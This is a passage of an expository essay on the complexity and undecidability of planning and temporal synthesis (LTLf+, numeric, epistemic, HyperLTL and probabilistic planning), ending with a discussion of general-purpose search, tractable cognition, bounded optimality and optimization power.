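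*Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents the first two solvers for LTLf+ and PPLTL+, logics that make statements about the finite beginnings of infinite traces. One solver turns every part of the formula into a condition about what happens infinitely often. The other treats "at least one beginning" and "every beginning" separately, because their truth can change only once. After the robot reaches a goal or someone breaks a rule, nothing later in the trace can undo it.

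For the goal ∀(eastOpen ∨ westOpen) → ∀∃ inCharger, the game splits into a part where people have always kept the regulation and a part where they have broken it. The robot wins everywhere in the second part, so the solver marks those positions as won and then solves the first part, where the robot's only remaining goal is to keep returning to the charger. In general, *d* such one-time statements give up to 2ᵈ parts, and the solver starts with the parts that play cannot leave.

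If the formula also has *k* statements about what happens infinitely often or almost always, the simpler solver takes time bounded by the number of positions raised to a power proportional to *k* + *d*. Splitting the game makes that power proportional to *k* alone. In tests on a laptop with a one-hour limit per task, splitting often, but not always, gave a significant advantage, and Hausmann and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

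De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations*, added four algorithms for weak games to the same program and tested them, also on a laptop but with a ten-minute limit for each task. Their benchmarks were families of formulas that grow with a parameter, such as a binary counter with an increasing number of bits. Overall, obligations took about as long as LTLf goals. On most families, the algorithm with a linear worst case was slower than those with a quadratic worst case. De Giacomo and colleagues mainly blame their implementation, because finding the groups of connected states requires a single description of all the moves, which can become too large to store.

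In the counter test, constructing the automaton took nearly all the time, so the choice of game-solving algorithm hardly mattered. In another test, minimization removed about 99 percent of the states but had little effect on the running time. The solvers represent sets of states by formulas over bits, and dividing the number of states by 100 saves only about seven bits.

### Why the second exponential often stays away

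For LTLf formulas, determinization seldom causes the exponential growth possible in the worst case. Hausmann and colleagues report that researchers often find the deterministic automaton to be smaller than the nondeterministic one.

The formula X x ∨ X ¬x shows how this can happen. Its nondeterministic automaton has four states: the start, a state that requires x, a state that requires ¬x, and a state in which nothing more is required. The deterministic automaton does not have to guess, so it merges the two middle states and has only three. The subset construction creates states only for combinations of guesses that can occur together, and minimization then merges states that no future trace can distinguish. The worst case requires a formula for which nearly every combination occurs and none can be merged.

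Planning goals are usually short, and a solver benefits from this if it treats the domain separately. An earlier method for finding best-effort plans wrote both the domain and the goal as LTLf formulas, so its game could be doubly exponential in the size of the domain as well as the goal. De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu (2023), in *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains*, treated the two separately and obtained a solver that scales much better, with only a small overhead compared with finding strong plans.

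Even an automaton with few states can be difficult to store, because at each step it reads a setting of all the propositions. With 20 propositions there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible settings, or *letters*. A table for an automaton with three states would need over three million entries, one for each pair of state and letter. This problem is separate from determinization and also affects PPLTL.

Solvers avoid the table with *binary decision diagrams*, which test one variable at a time and share identical parts. If the next state depends only on whether the robot is in B, the diagram for that state has one test and two results, whatever the other 19 propositions are. In Spot's version, the results are the names of the next automaton states, and the game is played on the diagram, where the environment chooses the branch at tests on inputs and the system chooses at tests on outputs. These diagrams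 can still be large, and their size can depend heavily on the order of the tests.

The doubly exponential growth does appear in formulas designed to produce it. Duret-Lutz and colleagues included two families of such formulas, adapted from work by Orna Kupferman and Adin Rosenberg. Formula length grows linearly with a parameter *n* in one family and slightly faster in the other, while the size of the smallest deterministic automaton grows doubly exponentially in both. The formulas use blocks of letters between # signs and a marker $, as in the block game. For *n* = 3 in the second family, Spot's older method built a nondeterministic automaton with 1,381 states, a deterministic one with 6,454, and a minimal one with 6,207. Spot's new method was usually the fastest in their translation tests, but the older one was faster on these two families.

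### What a benchmark can show about a worst case

A 2EXPTIME lower bound describes how the running time must grow on some formulas as they get longer. A benchmark is a fixed, finite list, so a solver can handle 89 percent of it without contradicting the bound. A program could even store the right answers to all 1,585 specifications and return each one immediately, without changing the complexity of synthesis.

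The results show that many of the formulas people submit lack the structure that makes synthesis hard. This finding is useful to an engineer with a similar specification. It may not apply as well to other specifications, because people may avoid writing or submitting ones that no tool can handle.

It is also unclear why no tool solved 128 of the specifications in 30 minutes. Their deterministic automata may be very large, they may have too many variables, or the right heuristic may not exist yet. The new version of SemML built 102 more circuits than the old one from the same formulas, which suggests that some failures are due to the tools.

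A family of formulas with a growing parameter provides better evidence because it shows how running time increases, though only for that family. For the block game, running time increases because the answer gets larger. SemML, for example, builds its circuits from Mealy machines, and a Mealy machine must list every memory state the game requires.

With such growth, a faster solver can handle only slightly larger problems. If a tool took one second for blocks of four digits and its running time were proportional to the number of states, it would take 18 hours for five digits and about nine million years for six.

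## Goal languages for which no algorithm exists

Given enough time and memory, a solver would finish even the block game with six digits, but the problems for the goal languages below are *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm finishes with the right answer on every input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the halting problem (determining whether a given program ever stops) is undecidable. Most later undecidability proofs encode the halting problem in a new problem, much as the proofs in earlier sections encode Turing machines with a limited tape.

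The earlier upper bounds all relied on a finite list of states or belief states, so a search through it had to end. In each problem below, something can grow without limit, so the list is infinite.

### Numbers

If the robot's world also contains whole numbers, such as counts of its pickups and deliveries, a goal can require as many deliveries as pickups, with no upper limit on either. In 2002 Malte Helmert classified numeric planning by what goals, preconditions and effects may contain, and found it undecidable in general and under many restrictions. Lauer, Zhang and colleagues restate his scheme in *PSPACE Planning With Expressivity Beyond STRIPS*. A condition may compare a numeric variable with zero, another constant or another variable, and an effect may add a constant to a variable or set it to a constant.

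The proof encodes a *counter machine*, a program that can only add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, and test whether it is zero. The following planning task encodes a program that doubles *x* and leaves the result in *y*. The task uses one fact per program line to track which line the program is on.

| Action | Possible when | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | at line 1, *x* = 0 | go to line 4 |
| 1b | at line 1, *x* > 0 | subtract 1 from *x*, go to line 2 |
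| 2 | at line 2 | add 1 to *y*, go to line 3 |
| 3 | at line 3 | add 1 to *y*, go to line 1 |

The goal is to be at line 4. From *x* = 3 and *y* = 0, the only plan takes actions 1b, 2 and 3 in order three times, then 1a. It has ten actions and leaves *y* at 6. At most one action is possible in each state, so a plan exists exactly when the program halts.

This program always halts, but Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that two counters are enough for any computation. One counter can store several numbers in the form 2ᵃ × 3ᵇ × 5ᶜ. Doubling it adds 1 to *a*, and similar programs handle *b* and *c*, with the other counter as working space. An algorithm for numeric planning would therefore solve the halting problem. The construction needs only tests on single numbers and additions of constants, and *Structurally Restricted Fragments of Numeric Planning* confirms that planning is undecidable for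 tasks this simple.

The world model causes the undecidability here, because the goal is a single fact and contains no numbers. Helmert showed that planning is decidable if only the goal may test numbers and effects add or assign constants. Lauer and colleagues prove that it is then PSPACE-complete, the same as without numbers. Since no precondition depends on a number, a plan can repeat any loop of actions any number of times, and each repetition changes the numbers by the same amount. The planner only has to find how many repetitions of each loop give the required totals. This is a system of linear equations over whole numbers, and if it has a solution, it has one with at most exponentially large values. The resulting plan is at most exponentially long, and a nondeterministic machine can guess and check it in polynomial memory.

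However, a richer goal language can cause undecidability by itself. Suppose several numbers start at 0, each action adds 1 to one of them, and goals can be polynomial equations. The goal *x*² − 2*y*² = 1 with *y* > 0 has a five-action plan, which makes *x* = 3 and *y* = 2. In general, a plan exists exactly when the equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide this for every polynomial equation.

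Very few numbers are enough for undecidability when preconditions can test them. Gnad, Helmert and colleagues (2023), in *Planning over Integers*, use two numbers and one control variable with finitely many values. They encode rules like the one in the Collatz conjecture, which halves an even number and replaces an odd number *n* with 3*n* + 1. Starting from 7, the plan applies the rule once as follows:

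1. Subtract 2 from *x* and add 1 to a buffer, three times. This leaves *x* = 1 and a buffer of 3, so the number was odd.
2. Set the control variable to "odd" and add 2 to *x*, which makes 3.
3. Add 6 to *x* and subtract 1 from the buffer until the buffer is empty, which makes 21.
4. Add 1 to *x* and reset the control variable. The result is 22 = 3 × 7 + 1.

Nobody knows whether repeatedly applying the Collatz rule reaches the goal of 1 from every starting number. John Conway proved in 1987 that for some rule of this type, no algorithm can decide which starting numbers lead to 1.

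In *Simple Numeric Planning with Two Variables is Decidable*, Helal and Lakemeyer (2025) show that removing the control variable makes the problem decidable. The values of the two variables give a point in the plane, and the preconditions divide the plane into finitely many regions. The same actions are possible throughout a region. Plans can leave a region at infinitely many points, but these points form evenly spaced rows, and the algorithm searches over whole rows.

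| Variables in the task | Plan existence |
|---|---|
| One number | Decidable |
| Two numbers | Decidable |
| Two numbers and one control variable | Undecidable |
| Three numbers | Undecidable |

### Temporal goals over data

The LTL and LTLf formulas discussed so far describe yes-or-no facts. *LTLf modulo theories* replaces the facts with conditions on data, such as *x* ≥ 0. With *lookback*, a formula can also use the value of *x* one moment earlier, written x̄.

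In an example by Winkler (2025), in *First-Order LTLf Synthesis with Lookback (Extended Version)*, Alice runs a computing task in the cloud. Each day the task uses *x* units of resources, and Alice sets a limit *y*. She wants tomorrow off, so today's limit must exceed tomorrow's use, which can rise by at most 2. Her specification is

G(x ≥ 0 ∧ x − x̄ ≤ 2) → X(ȳ > x),

and she can realize it by setting any limit above *x* + 2.

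Formulas with lookback can easily encode a counter machine, because x = x̄ + 1 adds 1 to a counter. No algorithm can therefore decide even whether some trace satisfies a given formula of this kind.

Winkler cites a proof by Bhaskar and Praveen that synthesis over the integers is undecidable even if formulas can only compare numbers with one another and with constants, and so cannot contain "+ 1". The environment can still force the system to count exactly. When the system claims to add 1 to a counter, it writes a larger number. If it has added more than 1, some integer lies between the old and new values, and the environment wins by naming it. This method fails over the rational numbers, where there is always a value between two different numbers, and synthesis with such comparisons is decidable there.

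An LTLf formula with data and lookback describes both the goal and the rules of the world, so the undecidability of synthesis cannot be attributed to either alone. Undecidability requires both data with an unlimited range and lookback, which lets the formula compare values at different moments. If the data has a fixed finite range, the formula reduces to ordinary LTLf. Without lookback, synthesis is decidable for many kinds of data, including integers and rationals with linear arithmetic.

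Winkler's procedure extends the backward search for LTLf synthesis to the full language. It builds the automaton as if every condition on data were a plain fact. For each automaton state, it then calculates a condition on the numbers under which the system can win within *i* steps, for *i* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For Alice, the state after her choice is winning within one step if *y* > *x* + 2 (or if *x* < −2, which the rules exclude). The starting state is winning within two steps, because she can choose such a *y* for every *x* ≥ 0. The procedure stops when the conditions no longer change, which may never happen.

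A formula is *boundedly realizable* if some strategy always satisfies it within a fixed number of moments. The procedure finds a strategy for every such formula. In ordinary LTLf, every realizable formula is boundedly realizable, because the number of automaton states limits how long the system needs. With data, some realizable formulas are not boundedly realizable. In another of Winkler's examples, the environment first chooses a number *u* ≥ 0. A clock *x* starts at 0 and goes up by 1 at each moment, and the system must set *y* to *u*, keep it there, and reach a moment when *x* = *y*. The system only has to copy *u* and wait, but the wait lasts *u* moments, and the environment can choose any *u*. After *i* rounds, the procedure has covered only numbers up to about *i*, so it runs forever.

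Besides the two decidable cases above, Winkler's procedure settles every formula in two others. In the first, conditions on integers can test equality, remainders and comparisons with constants, but not whether one variable is larger than another. The second is *bounded lookback*, where chains of dependence between values at different moments have a fixed maximum length. The formula (x > x̄) U (x = y) does not have bounded lookback, because each value of *x* depends on the one before for as long as the "until" lasts. Winkler notes that many practical business processes do have it.

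### Goals that compare several runs

We can check every goal so far by looking at one trace at a time, but checking secrecy requires comparing traces. Suppose the robot receives public calls and private requests, and its warning light must not reveal the private requests. The robot violates this goal if two of its traces have the same public calls but different lights, so no single trace is a violation by itself.

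HyperLTL, which Michael Clarkson, Bernd Finkbeiner and co-authors introduced in 2014, places "for all traces" and "there is a trace" in front of an LTL formula. The secrecy goal becomes: for all traces π and π′,

(light in π ↔ light in π′) W (the public calls in π and π′ differ).

In 2018 Finkbeiner, Christopher Hahn and co-authors proved that HyperLTL synthesis is undecidable. Two conditions like the one above can require one light to depend only on calls from the east wing and another only on calls from the west wing. The system then works like two components that cannot communicate, and Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1990 that synthesis for such pairs is undecidable.

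The proof uses a Turing machine with an unlimited tape. The environment sends each component start signals, and after its *n*-th signal a component must write out the machine's *n*-th configuration. The formula requires the two configurations to be equal when the components have received the same number of signals, and requires one to follow from the other when one component is exactly one signal ahead. Neither component knows how many signals the other has received, so it has to write the correct configuration every time. The formula also requires the machine to halt eventually, so suitable components exist only if it does.

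This undecidability comes from the goal language, since there are finitely many facts and the world imposes no rules. Synthesis stays decidable if the secrets are nested, for example if one light may depend only on calls from the east wing and the other on calls from both wings. It is also decidable for formulas whose only quantifier is "there is a trace", and for formulas with any number of these quantifiers followed by a single "for all traces".

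### Goals about what others know

In *epistemic planning*, a goal can describe what agents know about the world and each other's knowledge. *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber) gives an example with two agents, here called Ann and Bob. The goal is for both to learn a fact *p* without either knowing that the other knows it. The plan is to tell each of them privately, first Ann and then Bob.

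A state in this kind of planning consists of possible worlds and, for each agent, a record of which worlds the agent considers possible from each world. At first neither agent knows whether *p* is true, so the state has two worlds. After someone tells Ann without Bob noticing, it has three, because it must also describe Bob's mistaken belief that nothing happened. States can keep growing in this way, so there may be infinitely many. A chain of worlds, in which Ann considers a world possible where Bob considers another world possible, and so on, can act as a counter whose value is the chain's length.

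Bolander and colleagues report that plan existence is undecidable in the full framework, even if actions change only beliefs, not facts. The undecidability comes from the world model, specifically from actions whose preconditions concern knowledge, such as "possible only if Bob knows that Ann knows *p*". If preconditions mention only facts, plan existence is decidable for every goal, however deeply its statements about knowledge are nested.

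The reason is that a goal's *depth*, the greatest number of nested "knows" in it, limits how much of a state it can depend on. "Ann knows *p*" has depth 1, and "Ann knows that Bob knows *p*" has depth 2. A goal of depth *d* depends only on worlds within *d* steps of the actual one, so the planner can ignore the rest. This leaves finitely many kinds of state to search, but their number grows extremely fast with depth. With two facts and two agents, there are 4 kinds at depth 0, one for each setting of the facts. At depth 1, each kind combines one of these settings with the set of settings each agent considers possible, which gives 4 × 2⁴ × 2⁴ = 1,024 kinds. At depth 2, each agent's set is drawn from those 1,024 kinds, which gives 4 × 2¹⁰²⁴ × 2¹⁰²⁴ = 2²⁰⁵⁰, or about 10⁶¹⁷.

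Planning for a goal of depth *d* is in (*d* + 1)-EXPTIME, so the running time is at most a tower of *d* + 1 exponentials. The goal for Ann and Bob has depth 2, which gives a triply exponential bound. If actions have preconditions about knowledge, the depth has no limit, because each action may depend on worlds further away than the next action does, and a plan can have any number of actions.

Bolander and colleagues examine actions whose preconditions mention only facts and whose effects change only beliefs. The order of such actions doesn't matter, and repeating an action eventually has no further effect on a goal of a given depth. For example, telling Ann *p* a second time adds nothing. The planner therefore only has to choose how often to use each action. Plan existence is in EXPSPACE, and is NP-complete if every action is a public announcement.

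### Reaching a probability when part of the world is hidden

Rintanen's 2EXPTIME result for partial observability concerns plans that are certain to succeed. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that planning becomes undecidable when the agent has only probabilistic information about the state and its plan has no time limit. The paper's results also cover goals about average reward and about avoiding certain states.

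When a plan must succeed with a required probability and the agent cannot see the full state, the world can be finite and small while the precision of the agent's beliefs grows without limit. Suppose an action tosses a hidden coin. If a plan repeats the action *n* times, all the coins come up heads with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is 1/32 for five actions and 1/64 for six, so the probability stores the number *n*. A plan can therefore write the successive values of a counter machine as rows of actions, and random checks inside the world can compare the lengths of the rows. A counting mistake changes the odds only slightly, but the plan has to repeat the whole computation many times, and the small differences add up until the plan falls below the required probability.

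Whether planning is undecidable depends on both the world and the goal. With full observability, Littman's problem of reaching a given success probability is EXPTIME-complete. With partial observability, planning is still decidable if the goal requires success with probability 1, or if the plan has a fixed maximum number of steps. Madani and colleagues' undecidability results also cover approximating the best plan, unless later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

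### What a search can still find

Even for an undecidable problem, a program may be able to find a solution whenever one exists. In numeric planning, it can try all plans with one action, then all plans with two, and so on. If no plan exists, it runs forever. Such a program is called a *semi-decision procedure*. One also exists for epistemic planning, and for probabilistic goals if the plan must succeed with more than a given probability. For secrecy goals that only use "for all traces", a program can similarly try all systems with one memory state, then two, and so on, but it misses any solution that needs infinite memory.

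No algorithm can confirm every case where no numeric plan exists. If one could, running it alongside the search for a plan would decide every task. For the same reason, no algorithm can calculate a maximum length for the shortest plan from the task description, since a planner could then try all plans up to that length and stop. The length of the shortest plan can therefore grow faster than any computable function of the task's size, whereas the binary counter's plan grew exponentially.

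A practical planner therefore stops at some limit and returns a plan, a proof that none exists, or "unknown". It can sometimes prove that no plan exists by solving an easier problem. Deleting all numeric preconditions never makes a valid plan invalid, so if the remaining PSPACE problem has no solution, neither does the original.

A planner can also look for a way for the environment to win. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, do this for specifications of *shields*, components that override a learned controller when it would break a safety rule. Their method makes *k* copies of the variables, one for each moment, and asks a solver whether the environment can force a violation within those moments. One specification is

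G((x < 2 → X(y > 1)) ∧ (x ≥ 2 → y < x)),

where the environment chooses *x* and the system chooses *y*, both integers. For *k* = 1 there is no forced violation. For *k* = 2 the solver finds one: the environment plays 1 and then 2, so the system needs an integer above 1 and below 2. A violation proves that no system can meet the specification. If the solver finds none for a given *k*, the environment may still be able to force one later.

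## Whether a general-purpose searcher must accept fewer goals

No program can settle every task in an undecidable goal language, and even for decidable languages a program may take impractically long. Both facts matter for John Wentworth's general-purpose search, which has to plan for a fairly broad range of goals but not for every goal with a short description. He says that handling every such goal would be NP-hard "almost by definition". Planning has stronger lower bounds, since even deciding whether a goal state is reachable is PSPACE-hard in a predictable world and EXPTIME-hard in one that can respond.

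### What no searcher can do

Suppose a searcher has three properties:

- It accepts every world and goal that some planning language can describe.
- It always answers correctly, so it returns a plan if one exists and otherwise reports that there is none.
- It runs in polynomial time.

If plan existence for a goal language is EXPTIME-hard, no polynomial-time searcher can find a plan for every solvable task in that language. EXPTIME-hardness means that a polynomial-time program can turn each input of any problem in EXPTIME into a planning task that has a plan exactly when the answer is yes. Running the searcher on that task and checking whether it returns a plan would then solve the original problem in polynomial time. P would therefore equal EXPTIME, which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem.

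The proof covers strong planning for reachability goals, and for every richer goal language, in a world that can respond. For classical planning, which is PSPACE-hard, the same argument shows only that such a searcher would imply P = PSPACE, which nobody has ruled out. A classical searcher that must write out its plan as a list of actions is impossible even if P = PSPACE, because the *n*-bit counter needs a list of 2ⁿ⁻¹ actions. The assumption that P ≠ PSPACE is needed only for classical searchers that may abbreviate their plans or give one action at a time.

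Planning remains hard even if every task is guaranteed to be solvable and the searcher only has to find the first action. If a problem is in EXPTIME, so is its complement, so any instance can be turned into two planning tasks, one solvable exactly when the answer is yes and the other exactly when it is no. The two can be combined into a single task in which the agent's first action commits it to one of them. The combined task always has a plan, and the correct first action gives the answer to the original instance. A searcher that always found that action in polynomial time would again make P equal to EXPTIME.

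### Fewer goals, some failures or more time

Every real searcher for such a language therefore lacks at least one of the three properties.

| What the searcher gives up | What its user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Some goals or worlds | Fast, correct answers, but some refusals | Bylander's method for operators without preconditions |
| Some correct answers | A fast reply to every request, but sometimes no plan or a wrong one | A solver with a time limit |
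| Polynomial time | A correct answer to every request, eventually | Working backwards through all states |

When a world has a compact description and can respond to the searcher's actions, planning is EXPTIME-complete even if the goal is a single fact. A fast and reliable searcher therefore has to limit which worlds it accepts, not only which goals. Replacing LTLf with PPLTL, or LTL with GR(1), lowers the complexity of synthesis from 2EXPTIME to EXPTIME, but neither PPLTL nor GR(1) allows a polynomial-time searcher.

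Researchers have long disagreed about whether a searcher should refuse some goals. Russell and Subramanian report in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman suggested in 1987 limiting the complexity of the environment, so that an agent could always work out the best action in time. Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil argued strongly against this in 1991 because a restricted language cannot express much of what applications require, so users have to do the missing work elsewhere.

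If no polynomial-time searcher can solve every task, then each one must fail on infinitely many. Otherwise, a programmer could store the correct answers to the failed tasks in a table, and the improved searcher would never fail. This proof doesn't show how common the failures are, which could be one task in three or one in a billion. The kind of failure also matters, because a user can see when the searcher answers "unknown" but may not notice that a plan doesn't work until somebody carries it out.

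A searcher that gives up polynomial time may return a correct answer too late to be useful. Russell and Subramanian use the term *calculative rationality* for the property of eventually returning what would have been the best choice when the computation started. A chess program with this property finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

### Heuristics for an environment

Wentworth thinks general-purpose search can be efficient because realistic environments have structure that a searcher can exploit. His main example is *problem relaxation*, which means ignoring some of a problem's constraints to make it easier to solve. Someone planning a trip to the shops may at first consider only when they are free, and add the other constraints later. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, and the searcher can use that distance to decide which corridors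 to explore first.

Planning programs generate heuristics in much the same way. A common relaxation ignores every delete list, so facts never become false. If preconditions are also positive, this is one of Bylander's polynomial cases, so the planner can quickly find a plan for the relaxed task and use its length as an estimate. For the delivery robot in room A, the relaxed plan for reaching the charger has two actions, which is the true number. For the thirty-bit counter, the relaxed plan uses each of the 30 operators once, because bits that reach 1 never have to return to 0, but the true number of actions is 536,870,912. The same relaxation can therefore give a perfect estimate in one world and a useless one in another.

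Wentworth also argues that good heuristics depend much more on the environment than on the goal. Straight-line distance is a useful heuristic for any pair of points in a maze. If somebody's time is scarce, choosing a time slot first helps in planning meetings, holidays and visits to the cinema. A searcher can also store solutions to recurring subproblems, such as the route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and reuse them for many journeys.

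Wentworth relies on this claim in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, where he proposes finding the search process inside a trained AI system and pointing it at a goal that people choose. In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that search is less efficient than heuristics. A model that can do 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. If it compares even a million, the result depends mostly on which plans it generated, and changing the goal used to compare them may not change much. Wentworth replied that a general method can generate new heuristics, and that many of the old ones would still apply.

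Another commenter gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program whose heuristics estimate whether a move is likely to win. If its goal were instead to maximize the largest number of pawns it ever has, its table of solved endgames would be useless, and it would probably need a new one. (Taken literally, this goal is trivial, because a player starts with eight pawns and can never gain one. Keeping as many pawns as possible until the end would be a better example.) The environment is the same for both goals, because the rules of chess don't change. Both sides are partly right, because the table depends on the goal but the method of working backwards from final positions doesn't.

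On an explicit map of 1,000 towns, a table with a million entries can store the shortest distance between every two towns, and it serves every goal of the form "get to this town". Heuristics of this kind depend only on the environment. For LTLf goals in an environment that can respond, however, the running time can grow doubly exponentially with the size of the goal while the environment stays fixed. Preparing for the environment cannot remove this growth, because a lower bound for a fixed environment applies to every program, including one that already contains all the useful information about that environment.

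Hard tasks may still be rare, and the solver results on submitted specifications suggest that they are rare among the specifications people write. But a general-purpose searcher can also call itself on subproblems, which Wentworth considers a strength, so its users choose only some of the tasks it has to solve.

### Tractable minds

People plan often and seldom take exponential time to do it. In cognitive science, Iris van Rooij and others have used this observation to constrain theories of the mind. Under the *tractable cognition thesis*, which van Rooij (2003) examines in *Tractable Cognition*, a function can describe a cognitive system only if the system can compute it with realistic resources. In the simplest version, the *P-Cognition thesis*, realistic means polynomial time.

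van Rooij (2015), in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing*, illustrates why exponential time is implausible. At 1,000 steps per second, an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps needs 12 days for an input of size 30 and 35,000 years for an input of size 50. She notes that theories of perception, language, reasoning and motor planning have all turned out to be NP-hard, whether they use logic, probabilities or neural networks. In her view, the cause is generality. A theory may describe people correctly on all the inputs they handle and still be intractable because it also covers inputs that they never handle. She calls such a theory an *overgeneralization*.

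"People can find a plan for any goal" would be an overgeneralization of this kind. Van Rooij proposes looking for restricted versions of such a theory that are tractable but still fairly general. Mapping the border between the tractable and intractable versions would show how general a mind with limited resources can be, "be it human or artificial".

This position conflicts with a common reply, that people solve intractable problems by using heuristics. In *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) argue that this explanation fails, and that theorists should revise their account of which function people compute. A heuristic that sometimes gives a different answer computes a different function. On this view, Wentworth's searcher solves a narrower problem that nobody has written down yet, rather than accepting a broad range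 of goals and occasionally failing. Both descriptions fit the same behaviour, but a user of a restricted goal language can check in advance whether a goal belongs to it, while a user of a heuristic searcher often has to run it to find out whether it can achieve the goal.

In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), van Rooij argues that the P-Cognition thesis, which requires polynomial time, may be too strict and could exclude correct theories. She prefers *fixed-parameter tractability*, which allows a running time of the form *f*(*k*) × *n*ᶜ, where *n* is the size of the input, *c* is a constant and *k* is some feature of the input that is small in practice. The function *f* may grow exponentially or faster, as long as it depends only on *k*. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews evidence from categorization, language and social reasoning. In several cases the P-Cognition thesis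 fails and the fixed-parameter version holds. In one case of social reasoning, the difficulty people have does not match the computational complexity.

Besold and Robere (2013), in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, propose the same requirement for models of cognitive capacities in AI. They also answer the objection that complexity theory doesn't apply here because it describes unbounded growth, while every real brain or computer is finite. They reply that hardness results should be read as limits on the size of the tasks a finite machine can handle comfortably.

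"Tractable" can mislead here, because *f* may grow arbitrarily fast. Bäckström and Jonsson show that looking for a plan with at most ℓ steps is fixed-parameter tractable in ℓ whenever the number of actions is below some fixed function of ℓ. The algorithm tries every sequence of actions. For the thirty-bit counter, this means up to 30 to the power 536,870,912 sequences, a number with about 793 million digits. Bäckström and Jonsson call the result counterintuitive because, by this measure, planning is hard only when the plan is very short and there are very many actions to choose from.

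### Short goals in large worlds

The goal is the most obvious small parameter in planning. A request for a parcel from room A takes only a few symbols to write, while a description of the hospital wing may take 300 facts. De Giacomo and Rubin separate domain complexity from goal complexity, which suggests that the goal's second exponential may not matter much in such cases.

This argument works on an explicit map because planning time is proportional to the size of the map times the size of the goal's automaton, which is the form that fixed-parameter tractability requires. The table assumes a map with a million states, a computer that handles a billion combinations per second, and automata of worst-case size, and it ignores constant factors.

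| Temporal parts in the goal | Predictable world | World that can respond |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.008 seconds | 0.26 seconds |
| 4 | 0.016 seconds | 66 seconds |
| 5 | 0.032 seconds | 50 days |
| 6 | 0.064 seconds | 585 million years |

Most goals are much easier than this. "A first, then B, and never C" has three temporal parts, and its automaton has three states instead of 256.

Planning from a compact description of the world can be intractable even when the goal is short. If planning in a world that can respond were fixed-parameter tractable in the length of the goal, every task with a one-fact goal could be solved in polynomial time, but those tasks are EXPTIME-hard. When goals are short, excluding temporal goals therefore makes the search little easier, because most of the difficulty comes from the world.

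Goals also may not be short. "Run the building according to the fire regulations" is one line, but the regulations may fill a book, and a planner has to take account of all of them. Assumptions about other people also lengthen the formula, as the rule about the two doors did. Goal complexity depends on the length of the full specification, which may be longer than the request.

### The best program for a given machine

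Russell and Subramanian judge programs instead of problems, so they avoid the question of which goals are tractable. They describe an agent by its *agent function*, which gives an action for every possible history of observations. A perfectly rational agent has the best agent function. Usually no program can produce it, because the world changes while the program calculates the best action. A chess program that searched every game to its end would choose perfect moves but lose on time.

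An agent function is *feasible* on a machine if some program on that machine produces each action at the moment it is due. This is a stronger condition than being computable, which only requires that the answer arrive eventually. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program for the same machine does better. In symbols, for a machine M and a set E of environments with known probabilities, it is

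l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E) over all programs l that run on M,

where V is the average value of what happens when M runs l. Such a program always exists if the machine's memory is finite. For 8 megabytes of memory, there are 2 to the power 67,108,864 possible programs, and at least one of them is the best.

Their example of three decision rules shows that the best program depends on the machine's speed. The rules take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The agent must answer at a random moment in the first ten seconds, using the best answer it has by then. Running only the 7-second rule is worth 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 on average, because it has a 30 percent chance of finishing in time. Running the two quicker rules one after the other is worth 0.25, and no program does better. On a machine twice as fast, the 7-second rule alone is worth 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455, while the two quicker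 rules together are worth only 0.375.

A bounded-optimal searcher has no reason to reject a goal that it can sometimes do something useful with. It fails on tasks where success would take more time than it is worth. Worst-case complexity is a special case of this approach. Russell and Subramanian define a program as *asymptotically* bounded-optimal if, for large enough environments, its worst result on a machine some constant factor faster is at least as good as any other program's worst result on the original machine. If wrong answers are worth nothing and correct answers are worth less the later they come, these programs are exactly the optimal algorithms of classical complexity theory. The hardness theorems therefore describe the case of a user who would accept a correct answer however late it came and has no use for a partly correct one.

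Finding the bounded-optimal program is itself a difficult problem. Sanmay Das, a computer scientist who supports bounded optimality as a goal, points out that the best program depends on which tasks the agent will face, and that there is no obvious way to decide which tasks to expect. He adds that designing the best agent will typically be intractable even when the tasks are known. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) raises a similar objection to three proposals about the mind, including the idea that evolution gave people the best use of their limited resources. Rich and colleagues argue that these proposals move the intractable problem from the mind to evolution without solving it.

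### Optimization power in bits

Bounded optimality compares programs by the value of their results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, proposed a measure of results that does not depend on any machine. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he starts with a set of possible outcomes and an agent's preferences among them. He counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one that occurred, and compares this number with the total:

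bits = log₂ (all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

An outcome in the best half scores 1 bit, and one in the best thousandth scores about 10 bits. Each additional bit halves the size of the target.

The measure describes how small a target the agent hit, which has little to do with how much work it took. Putting 20 independent switches in one particular setting is a small target, but each switch takes one action and no choice affects any other. The counter task has a larger target, since it only requires setting the top bit.

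| | 20 switches | 30-bit counter |
|---|---|---|
| Possible states | 1,048,576 | 1,073,741,824 |
| States that meet the goal | 1 | 536,870,912 |
| Optimization power | 20 bits | 1 bit |
| Actions | at most 20 | 536,870,912 |

The lobby with two doors also shows that the number of bits needed to specify a choice doesn't determine the time needed to compute it. The correct door is one of two, so specifying it takes 1 bit, but no polynomial-time program can always find it.

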